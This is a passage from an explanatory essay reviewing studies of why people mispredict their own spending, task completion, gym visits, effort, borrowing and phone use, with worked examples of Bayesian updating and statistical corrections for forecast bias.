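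| Holiday, listed first | 624 | 517 | +107 | 0.76 |
| Single event, predicted first | 48 | 51 | −3 | 0.94 |
| Single event, listed first | 105 | 80 | +24 | 0.72 |

The list removed the bias in weekly forecasts, which were far too low without it. But it also raised forecasts that needed little or no correction, making them too high. For weekends, holidays and single events, the list increased the bias.

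This failure makes sense, because each item on a list adds to the total and people aren't told to subtract anything. The lists weren't accurate either. In the first weekly study, people bought only about half of the things they had listed, and about half of what they bought wasn't on the list. Their predicted totals were right because the things they forgot to list cost about as much as the things they listed but never bought. Across all the studies, the correlation between predicted and actual spending was about the same with and without the list, so listing didn't make it easier to predict who would spend more.

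Even the success with weekly forecasts may be partly luck. In both weekly studies, the people who listed first also spent more than the others. The list probably didn't cause this, because both groups had written one before the week began. Most of the spending figures were also estimates made afterwards. If people forgot some small purchases, the forecasts that look too high were closer to actual spending than they seem.

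### Reasons why next week might be different

Howard, Hardisty and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Neutralizing the Expense Prediction Bias*, argue that people underestimate their future spending because they think of a typical week. They asked 55 students to think aloud while predicting their expenses for the coming week. Typical expenses such as groceries came up in 84% of the recordings, and expenses specific to that week came up in 55%.

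A typical week is a poor guide to average spending because spending can rise far above its usual level but can't fall below zero. Suppose a man spends $200 a week in eight weeks out of ten and $500 a week in the other two, when his car breaks down or a friend gets married. If he predicts $200 every time, he'll be right in 80% of weeks, but his average is $260, so his forecasts have a bias of −$60.

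Howard and colleagues tested a remedy with 187 members of a Canadian credit union. Each week for five weeks, the members predicted their spending, then checked their bank accounts at the end of the week and reported what they had spent. Before the last prediction, a random half typed "3 reasons why your expenses for next week might be different" from usual. Their forecasts were 37% higher than the control group's, and were on average $7 too high, compared with $80 too low in the control group. Actual spending didn't clearly differ between the groups, so listing reasons seems to have changed the forecasts but not the behaviour.

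The kind of reasons people think up matters. In a second study, of about 1,000 Americans, some people gave three reasons why their next week would be similar to a typical one. They predicted spending 6% less than they remembered spending the week before, much like people who gave no reasons (9% less). People who gave reasons why the week would be different did not predict spending less than they remembered.

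Forecasts can become less accurate even when their bias is removed. If the man in the example raised every forecast to $260, his bias would be zero, but his mean absolute error would rise from $60 to $96, because he would now miss by $60 in every ordinary week. The question makes his individual forecasts more accurate only if his three reasons help him tell which weeks will be expensive. Among the credit union members, the question reduced the share who predicted too little from 66% to 48%. This made overestimates and underestimates more balanced, but it doesn't show that the errors got smaller.

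Howard and colleagues calculated the dollar figures by averaging the logarithms of the amounts and converting the result back. This gives less weight than an ordinary average would to very expensive weeks, the weeks the question should help people foresee. They report that the raw data show the same pattern.

### Planning backwards

People usually plan a task from the first step to the last. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin told some people to plan backwards, "starting with the very last step that needs to be taken" and working back to the present. Others planned forwards or weren't told which direction to use. In three experiments that recorded people's predictions but not what they then did, backward planners expected to finish later than the others. For example, students who imagined preparing for a date at 8 pm expected to be ready 31 minutes early if they planned backwards, compared with 43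 to 45 minutes in the other two groups.

A fourth experiment tested the method against outcomes. Adults recruited online each chose a project due within two weeks, such as renovating a bathroom or writing performance reviews, and later reported when they had finished. The table covers the 125 who reported finishing, with figures in days before the deadline.

| Planning instruction | Predicted finish | Actual finish | Too optimistic by |
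|---|---|---|---|
| No direction | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Forwards | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Backwards | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

Backward planning almost eliminated the bias. Compared with the average of the other two groups, slightly more than half of the reduction came from earlier finishing and the rest from later predictions. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin attribute the reduction to later predictions, but the backward planners in the table predicted almost the same date as people who planned in no particular direction, and finished nearly a day sooner than they did.

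Among these 125 people, neither difference was statistically significant by itself. The predictions clearly differed only among all 187 people who made one, including those who didn't finish or didn't reply. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gap shrank, but it can't show how much of the change was in the predictions and how much in the work.

Individual predictions improved less than the average prediction did. If the errors roughly followed a bell curve, the mean absolute error was about 2.1 days for backward planners, 2.3 for people given no direction and 3.1 for forward planners. Predictions were also a weak guide to who would finish earlier. Across the three groups, people who predicted finishing a day earlier than someone else finished only about 0.3 days earlier on average. The figure was somewhat higher for backward planners, but the difference was not quite statistically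 significant.

On average, the same people predicted 17.4 hours of work and later reported 17.3. Like the students with the computer tutorial, they seem to have misjudged when they would do the work rather than how much there was. It would therefore make sense for a remedy to focus on scheduling, as planning backwards from a deadline does.

### Naming obstacles and watching from outside

Asking people to name obstacles should help if they are optimistic because they forget what could go wrong, but it only sometimes does. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin cite a 2010 study by Peetz, Buehler and Wilson in which people who focused on possible obstacles predicted longer times. In experiments by Byram and by Hinds, however, telling people to consider problems or surprises had no effect. When Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) had people imagine how events might depart from their plan, their predictions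 didn't change either.

As Poon and colleagues concluded, people can acknowledge obstacles and still give their intentions just as much weight. Someone who badly wants to finish by Friday also has a motive to decide that her obstacles don't matter much.

Buehler, Griffin, Lam and Deslauriers (2012) tried to weaken that motive by asking people to picture the task as an outside observer would. A student, for example, would picture herself at her desk from across the room rather than through her own eyes. People who did this took obstacles more seriously and made less optimistic predictions. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) lists this among several methods that have reduced the planning fallacy but rarely removed it.

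In Buehler and colleagues' 1994 study, outside observers overestimated students' finishing times by about as much as the students underestimated them. Asking students to imagine an observer's prediction may be more accurate than asking a real observer, because students know things about their week that a stranger doesn't, but a direct comparison is needed to test this.

### Saying when and where

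An implementation intention is a plan that states when and where a person will act, such as "I'll start the essay in the library at nine on Tuesday". Koole and van't Spijker (2000) tested whether such plans reduce the planning fallacy by comparing predicted and actual completion times. People who made the plans were more optimistic about when they would finish, but they also finished sooner, with fewer interruptions, and the gap between prediction and outcome was smaller.

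This method makes the student's forecast more accurate by changing her behaviour, so that she does what she said she would. Without that change, the forecast would have become less accurate. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin cite a 2003 study by Buehler and Griffin in which asking for a detailed, concrete plan increased the optimistic bias.

The method therefore suits a student who wants to hand in her essay on time, but not a university that surveys a few students to predict when the rest will hand in theirs.

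### Remembering past forecasts

In the 1994 computer experiment, students recalled how far ahead of past deadlines they had finished. Friesdorf instead asked people how much later they had finished than they had predicted. That question seems more useful, since someone who usually finishes two days later than she predicts could add two days to her next prediction.

Friesdorf's first two studies tested whether awareness of past lateness is enough to reduce the error. In the first, 186 students estimated how often they finished later or earlier than predicted, and their answers averaged 36% of the time for later and 25% for earlier. Half answered before predicting when they would finish a current project, and half answered afterwards. The first group predicted 12.1 days on average and the second 11.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

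In the second study, some students read an article explaining the planning fallacy. All the students then imagined an essay due in 14 days and predicted when either they or a typical student at their university would finish it. The article raised the average prediction for the typical student from 10.0 to 11.9 days. The average prediction students made for themselves was 10.5 days with or without the article, so those who read it seem to have believed it but applied it only to others.

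The students may have explained away their past lateness, but they also had only a modest amount of it to correct for. A student who believes she is late 36% of the time and early 25% of the time has some reason to add a little to her forecast, but she can't work out how much from those percentages.

In four more experiments, participants listed five or six similar past projects and stated how many days before or after their predicted date they had finished each one. In the full version, they also made a first prediction, saw the average of their past errors, and were told to adjust their prediction by that average "unless you believe that you have better information available". Control groups made a prediction without this exercise. Participants reported their own finishing times in all four experiments.

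Among students in the first of these experiments, the exercise moved the average prediction from 2.1 days before the deadline to 1.2. The bias fell from about 1.2 days to 0.4, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. A survey error also lost the answers of some people who probably finished on the day of the deadline.

The second experiment, with American adults, had a larger effect. The control group predicted finishing 2.1 days before the deadline and finished 0.9 days before it. The group that recalled its past errors predicted 1.4 days and finished 1.9 days before the deadline. The control group was too optimistic by 1.3 days, while the recall group was too pessimistic by about half a day. More than half of that difference came from people finishing sooner. Friesdorf hadn't expected the exercise to affect finishing times, and speculates that thinking about their past expectations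 motivated people to meet them.

It is also odd that these participants moved their forecasts later in that experiment. On average, they remembered finishing past projects 0.8 days earlier than predicted, so following the instruction would have moved their forecasts earlier. They may have misread the average or guessed that the researcher wanted a later date, since the example in the instructions described someone who tended to finish late.

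In the third experiment, a programming error lost the final predictions of two groups, including the one that did the full exercise, and the remaining versions didn't clearly reduce the bias. In the fourth experiment, people who recalled their past errors were 0.4 days too pessimistic on average, while the control groups were 0.4 days too optimistic. The spread of errors was also about the same, so the exercise is unlikely to have changed the size of a typical error much.

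The exercise didn't clearly improve how well predictions distinguished early finishers from late ones. In the fourth experiment, predictions and outcomes correlated at 0.33 to 0.50 in every group except the one that did the full exercise, where the correlation was 0.09. Friesdorf suggests that people make a crude adjustment rather than calculating one from their own history, and the results support this. A formula could apply the average past error exactly, but it would need recorded predictions, since someone's memory of what she predicted three essays ago may be no more accurate than her memory of her phone use.

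### The ideal answer first

Tanner and Carlson (2009), in *Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers*, propose that when people predict their own behaviour, they first assume they will behave ideally and then look for evidence that supports this. If so, people should give similar answers when asked what they will do and what they would do in an ideal world.

One way to reduce the error is to ask people about their ideal behaviour before asking them to predict their actual behaviour. In the dissertation *Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers*, Tanner (2008) first asked people "In an ideal world, how often would you exercise next week?" and then "How often will you exercise next week?" People who have already given their ideal answer have less reason to give it again as their prediction. In ten studies, the second answers were less optimistic than answers to the ordinary question asked alone, closer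 to people's past behaviour, and better at predicting their future behaviour.

People in the control condition answered the same final question, so the difference must come from answering the ideal question first. This is one of the easiest methods to try, since it adds a single question and requires no records. It also affected decisions, as people with less optimistic forecasts were willing to pay less for products such as treadmills. The method might therefore have saved money for some of the gym members DellaVigna and Malmendier studied.

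Asking people separately for their ideal and their forecast doesn't always make the forecast realistic. Members of the Midwestern gym stated both a goal and a forecast, and the forecast was still 15 percentage points too high. If people answer the second question by lowering their ideal by some fixed amount, those who already do what they want, such as someone who swims every morning, could forecast too low.

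### A forecast for tomorrow's phone use

These experiments suggest that a forecast should start from a record of past behaviour, change only for a specific reason, and allow for errors in both directions. For example, a woman predicting how many minutes she will use her phone on holiday tomorrow could start from her recent daily use, adjust it only if she can say how the holiday will change it, and give a range above and below her estimate.

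For example, a woman wants to predict how many minutes she will use her phone tomorrow. She starts with her average over the past 30 days, which her phone logged as 175 minutes a day. Tomorrow will be different because she will be on holiday, so she checks the record from her last holiday, when she used her phone for 40 minutes a day more than in the month before. One holiday isn't much evidence, so she adds only half of that and predicts 195 minutes.

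To find the range, she sorts the 30 daily totals and sets aside the two lowest and the two highest. The remaining totals run from 120 to 250 minutes, or from 55 below her average to 75 above it. Subtracting 55 from 195 and adding 75 to it gives a range of 140 to 270 minutes.

She can be about 80% sure that tomorrow will fall within this range if it varies in the same way as the past 30 days. Sorting those 30 days creates 31 gaps, counting the spaces below the lowest and above the highest, and a new day is equally likely to fall into any of them. The range covers 25 of the 31 gaps, or about 81%. Setting aside three days at each end would leave exactly 80% of the old days in the range, but a new day would have only a 23/31 chance, or 74%, of falling inside it.

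| Step | Result in minutes | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Start from last month's logged average | 175 | Partly tested |
| Name a change and add half of its past effect | 195 | Inferred from research on spending |
| Take a range from the spread of past days | 140 to 270 | Inferred from arithmetic |

The evidence for using past averages is mixed. In a study of American phone users, repeating their latest average would have been about as accurate as their own forecasts, but gym members who saw a graph of their past visits didn't forecast any better. People may need to start their forecast from the average, not just look at it.

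The second step draws on work by Howard and colleagues, who showed that naming reasons for an unusual week can correct a bias in spending forecasts, but phone use may not have the same bias. Checking the log from the last holiday helps her avoid assuming that every change means more phone use, a mistake that unpacking encouraged with spending. Halving the difference is a rule of thumb.

The range could be too narrow, because holidays may vary more than ordinary days. She might use her phone for five hours during a long wait at the airport and hardly at all on a day at the beach. If she has logs from several holidays, she should use the spread from those days instead.

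She may also plan to use her phone less while she is away. The American phone users who made no special arrangement to cut down reduced their use by less than half as much as they expected. If she intends to save 30 minutes a day, a cautious forecast would subtract at most 15, though this too is an untested inference. If she sets a time limit on her apps, she should subtract more, since people with limits reduced their use by more than they predicted.

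## What repeated feedback changes

A well-worded question can improve a single forecast, but people make many forecasts repeatedly and could learn from their errors. A gym member who predicts her visits every month can compare last month's prediction with how often she went, then adjust the next one. Yet the members of the Midwestern gym had belonged for nearly three years on average and still predicted far too many visits. Either they drew the wrong conclusions from their past visits, or they never had a clear idea of how often they went.

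### One round of feedback

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, tested whether people draw the right conclusions when the behaviour is too recent to forget. On two dates in successive weeks, 187 people in Munich could do up to 40 screens of tedious work online. A typical screen had 40 sliders to drag to set positions and took about three and a half minutes. The first five screens paid €5, and each further batch of five paid less, down to 10 cents for the last. People could stop at any time. The researchers counted 20 screens or more, which took over an hour, as high effort.

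A few days before each work date, participants chose how many screens they wanted to commit to and said how likely they were to do at least 20. The commitment had a 5% chance of becoming binding, so people had a reason to choose carefully. The analysis excludes the 19 people whose commitments became binding, leaving 168.

| | First work date | Second work date |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to commit to high effort | 70.2% | 58.3% |
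| Average stated chance of high effort | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Put in high effort | 53.6% | 43.5% |

Before the first work date, participants' estimated chance for the second averaged 61.4%. After seeing how they behaved at the first, they lowered it to 53.7%, which reduced their bias from about 18 percentage points to 10.

Whether they lowered it enough depends on how well effort at the first date predicts effort at the second. Of the people who put in high effort at the first date, 73.3% put in high effort at the second, compared with 9.0% of the others. Those percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

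| | High effort at second date | Low effort at second date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High effort at first date | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Low effort at first date | 7 | 71 | 78 |
| Total | 73 | 95 | 168 |

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is simplest when written in odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The starting belief of 61.4% is equivalent to odds of 61.4 / 38.6, or 1.59. The rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the event happens divided by the chance of seeing it if the event doesn't.

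Of the 73 people who worked hard at the second date, 66 had also worked hard at the first (90%). Of the 95 who didn't, 24 had (25%). The likelihood ratio for high effort is therefore (66/73) / (24/95), or 3.58. For low effort it is (7/73) / (71/95), or 0.128. The revised odds are then

after high effort: 1.59 × 3.58 = 5.69, a chance of 85%

after low effort: 1.59 × 0.128 = 0.20, a chance of 17%.

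The paper gives 85.0% and 16.9%. Participants stated 83.6% and 19.2%, and chance could explain the differences. If all 90 people in the first group had said 85% and all 78 in the second had said 17%, the average would have been 53.4%, almost exactly the average of their actual answers.

### Learning correctly and staying too optimistic

Participants revised their beliefs about as much as they should have, but both groups were still about 10 points above the true figures of 73.3% and 9.0% because they had started out too optimistic. Their starting odds of 1.59 were about twice the true odds of 0.77. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by the same number whether the starting belief is right or wrong, so the revised odds were still about twice as high as they should have been.

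More rounds of feedback should reduce the error. Suppose a woman believes she works hard on either 80% or 30% of days, and thinks the higher rate is 80% likely. Her true rate is 30%. She starts by forecasting a 70% chance that she will work hard on a given day. If she slacks on two days, works hard on the third and slacks on two more, Bayes's rule moves her forecast to 57%, 42%, 53%, 40% and then 33%. Her forecasts are all above her true rate, even though she updates correctly each time.

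The published version, *Learning About One's Self* (2022), concludes that this kind of learning would eliminate naivete in the long run, but that extrapolates from one round of feedback. The match with Bayes's rule shows that people ended up with roughly the beliefs they should have had. It's weaker evidence about how much each person learned from her own first date, because the calculation gives everyone the same starting belief of 61.4%, and people already knew something about themselves. In the 152 cases where the researchers could compare beliefs in more detail, those who went on to work hard at the first date had begun with an average forecast of 79% for the second, and the others with 37%, so much of the difference between the two groups existed before any feedback.

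Participants seem to have learned something about their self-control. Among people who wanted to commit to the same amount of work, forecasts made before the second date were more closely related to what they then did than forecasts made before the first. At the second date, about half of the participants counted zeroes in tables instead of moving sliders, which made no detectable difference to how well they learned. But the two tasks are much alike, since both are dull work on the same website for the same pay.

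People might have stated high chances to put pressure on themselves, because an accurate forecast could help them win €3. To check this, the researchers told a random half, after each forecast, that the prize depended on that forecast. That half didn't work detectably more than the others.

### Why they did not expect to learn

Before the first work date, participants divided a 100% probability among four outcomes: high effort on both dates, only on the first, only on the second, or on neither. Their answers show how informative they expected their effort on the first date to be about their effort on the second.

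Suppose a man predicts a 40% chance that he will work hard on both dates, and a 20% chance each that he will do so on only the first, only the second, or neither. By these figures, his chance of working hard on the second date is 40/60, or 67%, if he works hard on the first, and 20/40, or 50%, if he doesn't. He therefore expects to learn little from the first date about the second. The real shares were 39% for both dates, 14% for only the first, 4% for only the second and 42% for neither. With those shares, the chance of working hard on the second date is 73% after working hard on the first and 9% after not doing so.

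Participants also underestimated how much the first date would change their forecasts. Those who put in low effort at the first date had initially forecast 37% for the second, on average. Their own figures implied that they would lower this to 30% after a low-effort date, but they lowered it to 18%. Participants' initial figures also implied that the experience would raise their chance of winning the forecasting prize by 0.6 percentage points, but the actual increase was 4.8 points.

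The experiment doesn't show why people expected to learn so little. They may imagine a low-effort day as the result of bad luck, such as a headache, which wouldn't help them predict the following week. But someone who has just quit after eight screens knows that she was bored.

The mistake could be costly even for people who learn well. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann point out that a gym member who is too optimistic could still avoid the wrong contract by paying per visit for a month before deciding. But she'll do this only if she expects to learn from it.

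### Two weeks of daily phone predictions

The 25 American students who predicted their phone use every morning made a much longer series of forecasts. Bhat and colleagues built them a web app, WellScreen, which charted the previous morning's prediction alongside the student's estimate from memory and the phone's own figures. Each morning, the student saw the chart, wrote a short reflection and then predicted the new day's use. The feedback was only a day old and covered each kind of app separately.

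The students' predictions of their total use were almost exactly right on average, so there was hardly any bias to correct. But they still overestimated their use of entertainment apps and underestimated their use of social media and productivity apps by more than chance would easily explain.

Bhat and colleagues also tested whether the gap between predicted and logged use changed over the two weeks. For total use it barely changed, by less than a tenth of a minute per day. For social media it rose by 2.4 minutes a day, and for shopping apps it fell by 1.7. If the gap is prediction minus logged use, both changes are improvements, because the students predicted too little social media use and too much shopping. If it is only the size of the error, predictions of social media use got worse. The paper doesn't make clear which measure it used.

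The study had no control group that made predictions without seeing the log. The average error may have been small because of the feedback, because students treated their predictions as targets, or because the group would have been right on average anyway. Chen's planned trial on Douyin could help separate these explanations, since only some of the people who predict their use will also upload their real figures.

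Missing days are another problem. Only 9 of the 25 students recorded 14 days in a row. Another 10 missed some days and took about 16 days to finish, and the other 6 gave up after about five days on average. One student skipped a day because she had meetings and forgot about the app. If students tended to skip busy or unusual days, the days they did record were probably easier to predict.

Feedback may teach people how much they use their phones without changing how much they use them. Zimmermann's *Why We Prefer Awareness Over Action in the Attention Economy* describes a project in which students at IE University turned on their phones' screen-time tracking and sent in screenshots. They became more accurate at estimating their screen time, but the total didn't fall, and 48% said that tracking hadn't changed their behaviour. Knowing their usual screen time better should help people predict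 it if it doesn't change. However, Zimmermann doesn't report how much the estimates improved, and the students were estimating past use rather than predicting future use.

A single correction may do even less to change behaviour. In an online survey, 153 people estimated their screen time and then learned how far their estimates were from the phone's figure. More of them had guessed too low than too high, but learning their error didn't make them any keener to cut down. The survey didn't track their later predictions.

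### Borrowers who had been wrong before

Payday borrowers get feedback that is hard to ignore. A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, typically with $15 of interest per $100 borrowed for two weeks. Someone who expected to need only one loan finds out within weeks whether she was right, and if she wasn't, she pays interest again on another loan.

In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020) surveyed borrowers at 41 shops in Indiana in early 2019. The 1,205 people in the analysis estimated how likely they were to take out another payday loan within eight weeks, and a state database recorded whether they did. Their average estimate was 70%. Among those who received no incentive to stop borrowing, 74% borrowed again.

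Borrowers' average error was small, but it varied greatly with experience. People who had taken out three or fewer loans from the company in the past six months underestimated their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, while those with four or more were about right on average. A panel of 103 academics, regulators and other experts had expected borrowers to underestimate their chance by 30 points on average, so the panel's error was much larger than the borrowers'.

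Allcott, Kim and colleagues didn't follow new borrowers as they gained experience, so the difference may not come from learning. Frequent borrowers may simply find their own behaviour easier to predict, since someone who has taken ten loans in six months can easily expect another. The researchers argue that this kind of selection should work the other way, because people who foresee their borrowing should borrow less and so drop out of the experienced group. Their model implies this, but they couldn't observe it directly. They also found that experienced borrowers were more accurate mainly because they predicted more borrowing rather than because they borrowed less, a pattern that learning should produce.

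Experienced borrowers were no better than new ones at predicting their behaviour under an unfamiliar incentive. The researchers offered a random group $100 for avoiding payday loans for eight weeks. Borrowers expected the offer to lower their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%, but 70% of those who got it still borrowed, about 4 percentage points less than in the group without it.

Borrowers claimed only 44% of the $100 gift cards they had earned, compared with 76% of the $10 cards they received the day after the survey, so some may have forgotten about the offer. A borrower can know how often she runs out of money before payday without knowing how well she will remember a reward that arrives three months later.

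### Developers who stayed overconfident

Late feedback is one reason people learn poorly. A student who predicts when a thesis will be finished finds out months later whether the prediction was right, and may never write another thesis. Large software projects have the same problem. Psychologists sometimes call such settings "wicked" learning environments, in contrast to "kind" ones, where accurate feedback improves later judgements.

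Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, tried to create a kind environment for five student programmers and ten professionals. The developers estimated how long a small programming task would take and stated how likely the actual time was to fall within each of three ranges around the estimate. The narrowest ran from 90% to 110% of the estimate and the widest from 50% to 200%. They then did the task, immediately learned how far off the estimate was, and moved on to the next one. The students worked through 18 similar tasks, and the professionals did fewer.

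Most of the developers were overconfident at the start and stayed that way, so late feedback can't be the whole explanation. Those who improved chose their probabilities using an explicit rule instead of going by feeling, but some developers with a rule didn't improve. A rule could be as simple as "three of my last ten estimates were within 10% of the actual time, so I'll say 30%".

Feedback about confidence is also harder to learn from than feedback about effort in Munich, where one date was a strong clue to the next. Suppose a developer says there's a 60% chance that a task's actual time will be within 10% of her estimate, but the true chance is 30%. Over five tasks, she still has a 16% chance of being that close at least three times, which would seem to confirm her confidence. When she misses, she can blame the particular task, much as students explain away each late essay.

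Having developers reflect on their errors may not improve their estimates. In a randomised experiment, 20 software professionals estimated and completed the same five tasks. After each task, half reviewed their errors and spent at least 30 minutes writing down the causes and the lessons for the next one. Their estimates were no more accurate than the other half's, and their confidence was no more realistic. The experiment gives little support to the idea that people fail to learn only because they don't reflect, though with ten people in each group it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

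### Remembering visits and forgetting absences

In the Munich experiment, participants made their second forecast just two days after working. Gym members have to think back over months, and they are more likely to remember the days they went than the days they didn't. Sial and colleagues show that this selective memory can keep people too optimistic about how often they will go, however long they have been members.

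Suppose a woman goes to the gym on 25 days out of 100. She remembers all 25 visits but only half of the 75 days she stayed away, so visits make up 40% of the 62.5 days she remembers. If she thinks she forgets both kinds of day equally often, she'll conclude that she goes 40% of the time. After another hundred days like these, she'll reach the same estimate. Nothing she remembers contradicts it, so she could correct it only by looking at a record or by realising that absences are easier to forget.

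The real effect may be smaller. Sial and colleagues estimate that members remember nearly all of their visits and at most about 80% of their absences. At 80%, someone who goes on 23% of days would believe she goes on about 27%. Members recalled 32% on average, so either they forget more absences than that, or they fill the gaps in their memory with an optimistic guess.

Filling gaps in memory with guesses can look like selective forgetting. Suppose two people each forget a random half of the past 100 days, and both assume they went to the gym on 40% of the forgotten days. Someone who went 10 times remembers 5 visits and adds 20, so she reports 25. Someone who went 60 times remembers 30 and adds 20, so she reports 50. The first overestimates and the second underestimates, although neither is more likely to forget a day she skipped than a day she went. Evidence that people inflate their worst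 results most therefore doesn't show that they suppress bad memories.

Gym members who overestimated their past attendance by an extra 10 percentage points made forecast errors that were about 3 points larger. Sial and colleagues split the members in half by the size of their memory error. They estimated that the half with larger errors foresaw about a quarter of their self-control problem, compared with about half for the others. The two groups went to the gym about equally often. Huffman and others had earlier found the same link between memory and forecast among managers who competed for bonuses. These are correlations, so a general belief that one is doing well could be distorting both the memory and the forecast.

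People may also remember their past behaviour in ways that suit them, though Sial and colleagues describe their evidence for this as only suggestive. Virginia Tech's *Battling for Balance* (2017) describes research by Frank May in which people misremembered their past behaviour when they had the chance to indulge, especially if they were impulsive. For example, someone looking at cake might decide that she has been good on her diet lately. May recommends keeping a journal.

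Memory might also explain why experienced payday borrowers predicted better than experienced gym members. If people remember what they did better than what they didn't do, gym members would mostly remember the visits they are pleased about, which would make them too optimistic. Borrowers would remember the loans they had hoped to avoid, so their predictions would be more realistic. Nobody has tested this, and the much higher stakes of borrowing might also explain the difference.

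### Outcomes, errors and corrections

If a woman predicts her phone use each day, the phone could show her the outcome, such as how long she used it yesterday. It could also show her the average error in her predictions, such as 25 minutes too low. Or it could correct today's prediction for her by adding 25 minutes.

Showing people their past outcomes leaves them the most to work out for themselves. At the gym, the graph of past visits lowered members' forecasts only when they also learned that earlier participants had been too optimistic. Sial and colleagues think the information about others made the difference, because the effect was no larger for members with worse memories of their own visits. But the members who were told about earlier participants had also calculated their weekly average from the graph, which could have lowered their forecasts too.

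People may learn more easily from other people's errors than from their own. In a follow-up to the experiment with 20 software professionals, another 83 received feedback on estimates. Their confidence became more realistic when the feedback was about other professionals' estimates than when the same feedback was about their own. Gruschke, in *Empirical studies on software development effort uncertainty assessment*, instead suggests that feedback point out the tendencies in a person's own history. Developers would then not have to find a pattern in a list of errors themselves, but they would still have to accept it and act on it.

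The Munich results let us compare a simple correction with what people did on their own. The average forecast made before the first work date was 63.9%, and the result was 53.6%, an overestimate of 10.3 points. The correction subtracts those 10.3 points from the next forecast.

| Forecast for the second work date | Chance of high effort | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, before any feedback | 61.4% | +17.9 |
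| Repeat the result of the first date | 53.6% | +10.1 |
| Participants, after feedback | 53.7% | +10.2 |
| Participants, after feedback, minus 10.3 | 43.4% | −0.1 |

The correction removes almost the whole bias. The result is this close partly by luck, because with 168 people chance could easily have moved the true share by four points either way. But the comparison still shows that participants learned how hard they tend to work without allowing for their tendency to forecast too high. Repeating the first result fails for a different reason, because people worked less the second time.

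This correction suits a researcher forecasting a group, but it would be useless for one participant with one past result. Someone who gave herself a 64% chance and then put in low effort has an error of 64 points, and subtracting that from a new forecast of 30% gives a negative probability.

Even for amounts, such as minutes of phone use, a personal correction needs enough past predictions. Suppose a person's errors consist of a steady bias *b* and a random part with a standard deviation of *s*. Without a correction, her average squared error is *b*² + *s*². After *n* predictions she can subtract her average past error, which removes the bias but adds some noise of its own, so the average squared error becomes *s*² + *s*²/*n*. The correction therefore helps only if

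*n* > (*s* / *b*)².

With a bias of 25 minutes and a random part of 10, the correction helps after a single past error. The errors were much less regular in the 2020 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, in which about 2,000 American adults predicted their phone use for three weeks at a time. The control group's predictions were 6 minutes a day too low on average, while individual predictions missed by about 35 minutes, which suggests a standard deviation of very roughly 44. Someone with a steady bias of 6 minutes and a random part of 44 would need 54 predictions before the correction helped, which would take about three years at one prediction every three weeks. Many people presumably had a larger bias of their own, in either direction, and could correct it sooner.

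With few past predictions, it's safer to apply only part of the correction. If people's biases are spread around zero with a standard deviation of *t*, the best share of the average past error to remove is

*n* / (*n* + *s*² / *t*²).

For example, if *s* is 40 minutes and *t* is 20, she should correct for half of her average error after four predictions and four fifths of it after sixteen. In Friesdorf's experiments, people told to adjust by their average past error had only five or six remembered projects to average, so the correction would have been rough even if they had applied it perfectly.

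A correction also assumes that the person keeps making the same mistake. If a woman notices that her phone always adds 25 minutes, she may start adding 25 minutes herself, and the corrected forecast will then be 25 minutes too high. The phone can adapt if it keeps her original predictions and gives more weight to recent errors, but the correction is then noisier because it relies on fewer errors. A correction can also become outdated when her behaviour changes. If she starts a new job with a different commute, she may do better to discard her old errors and begin a new record.
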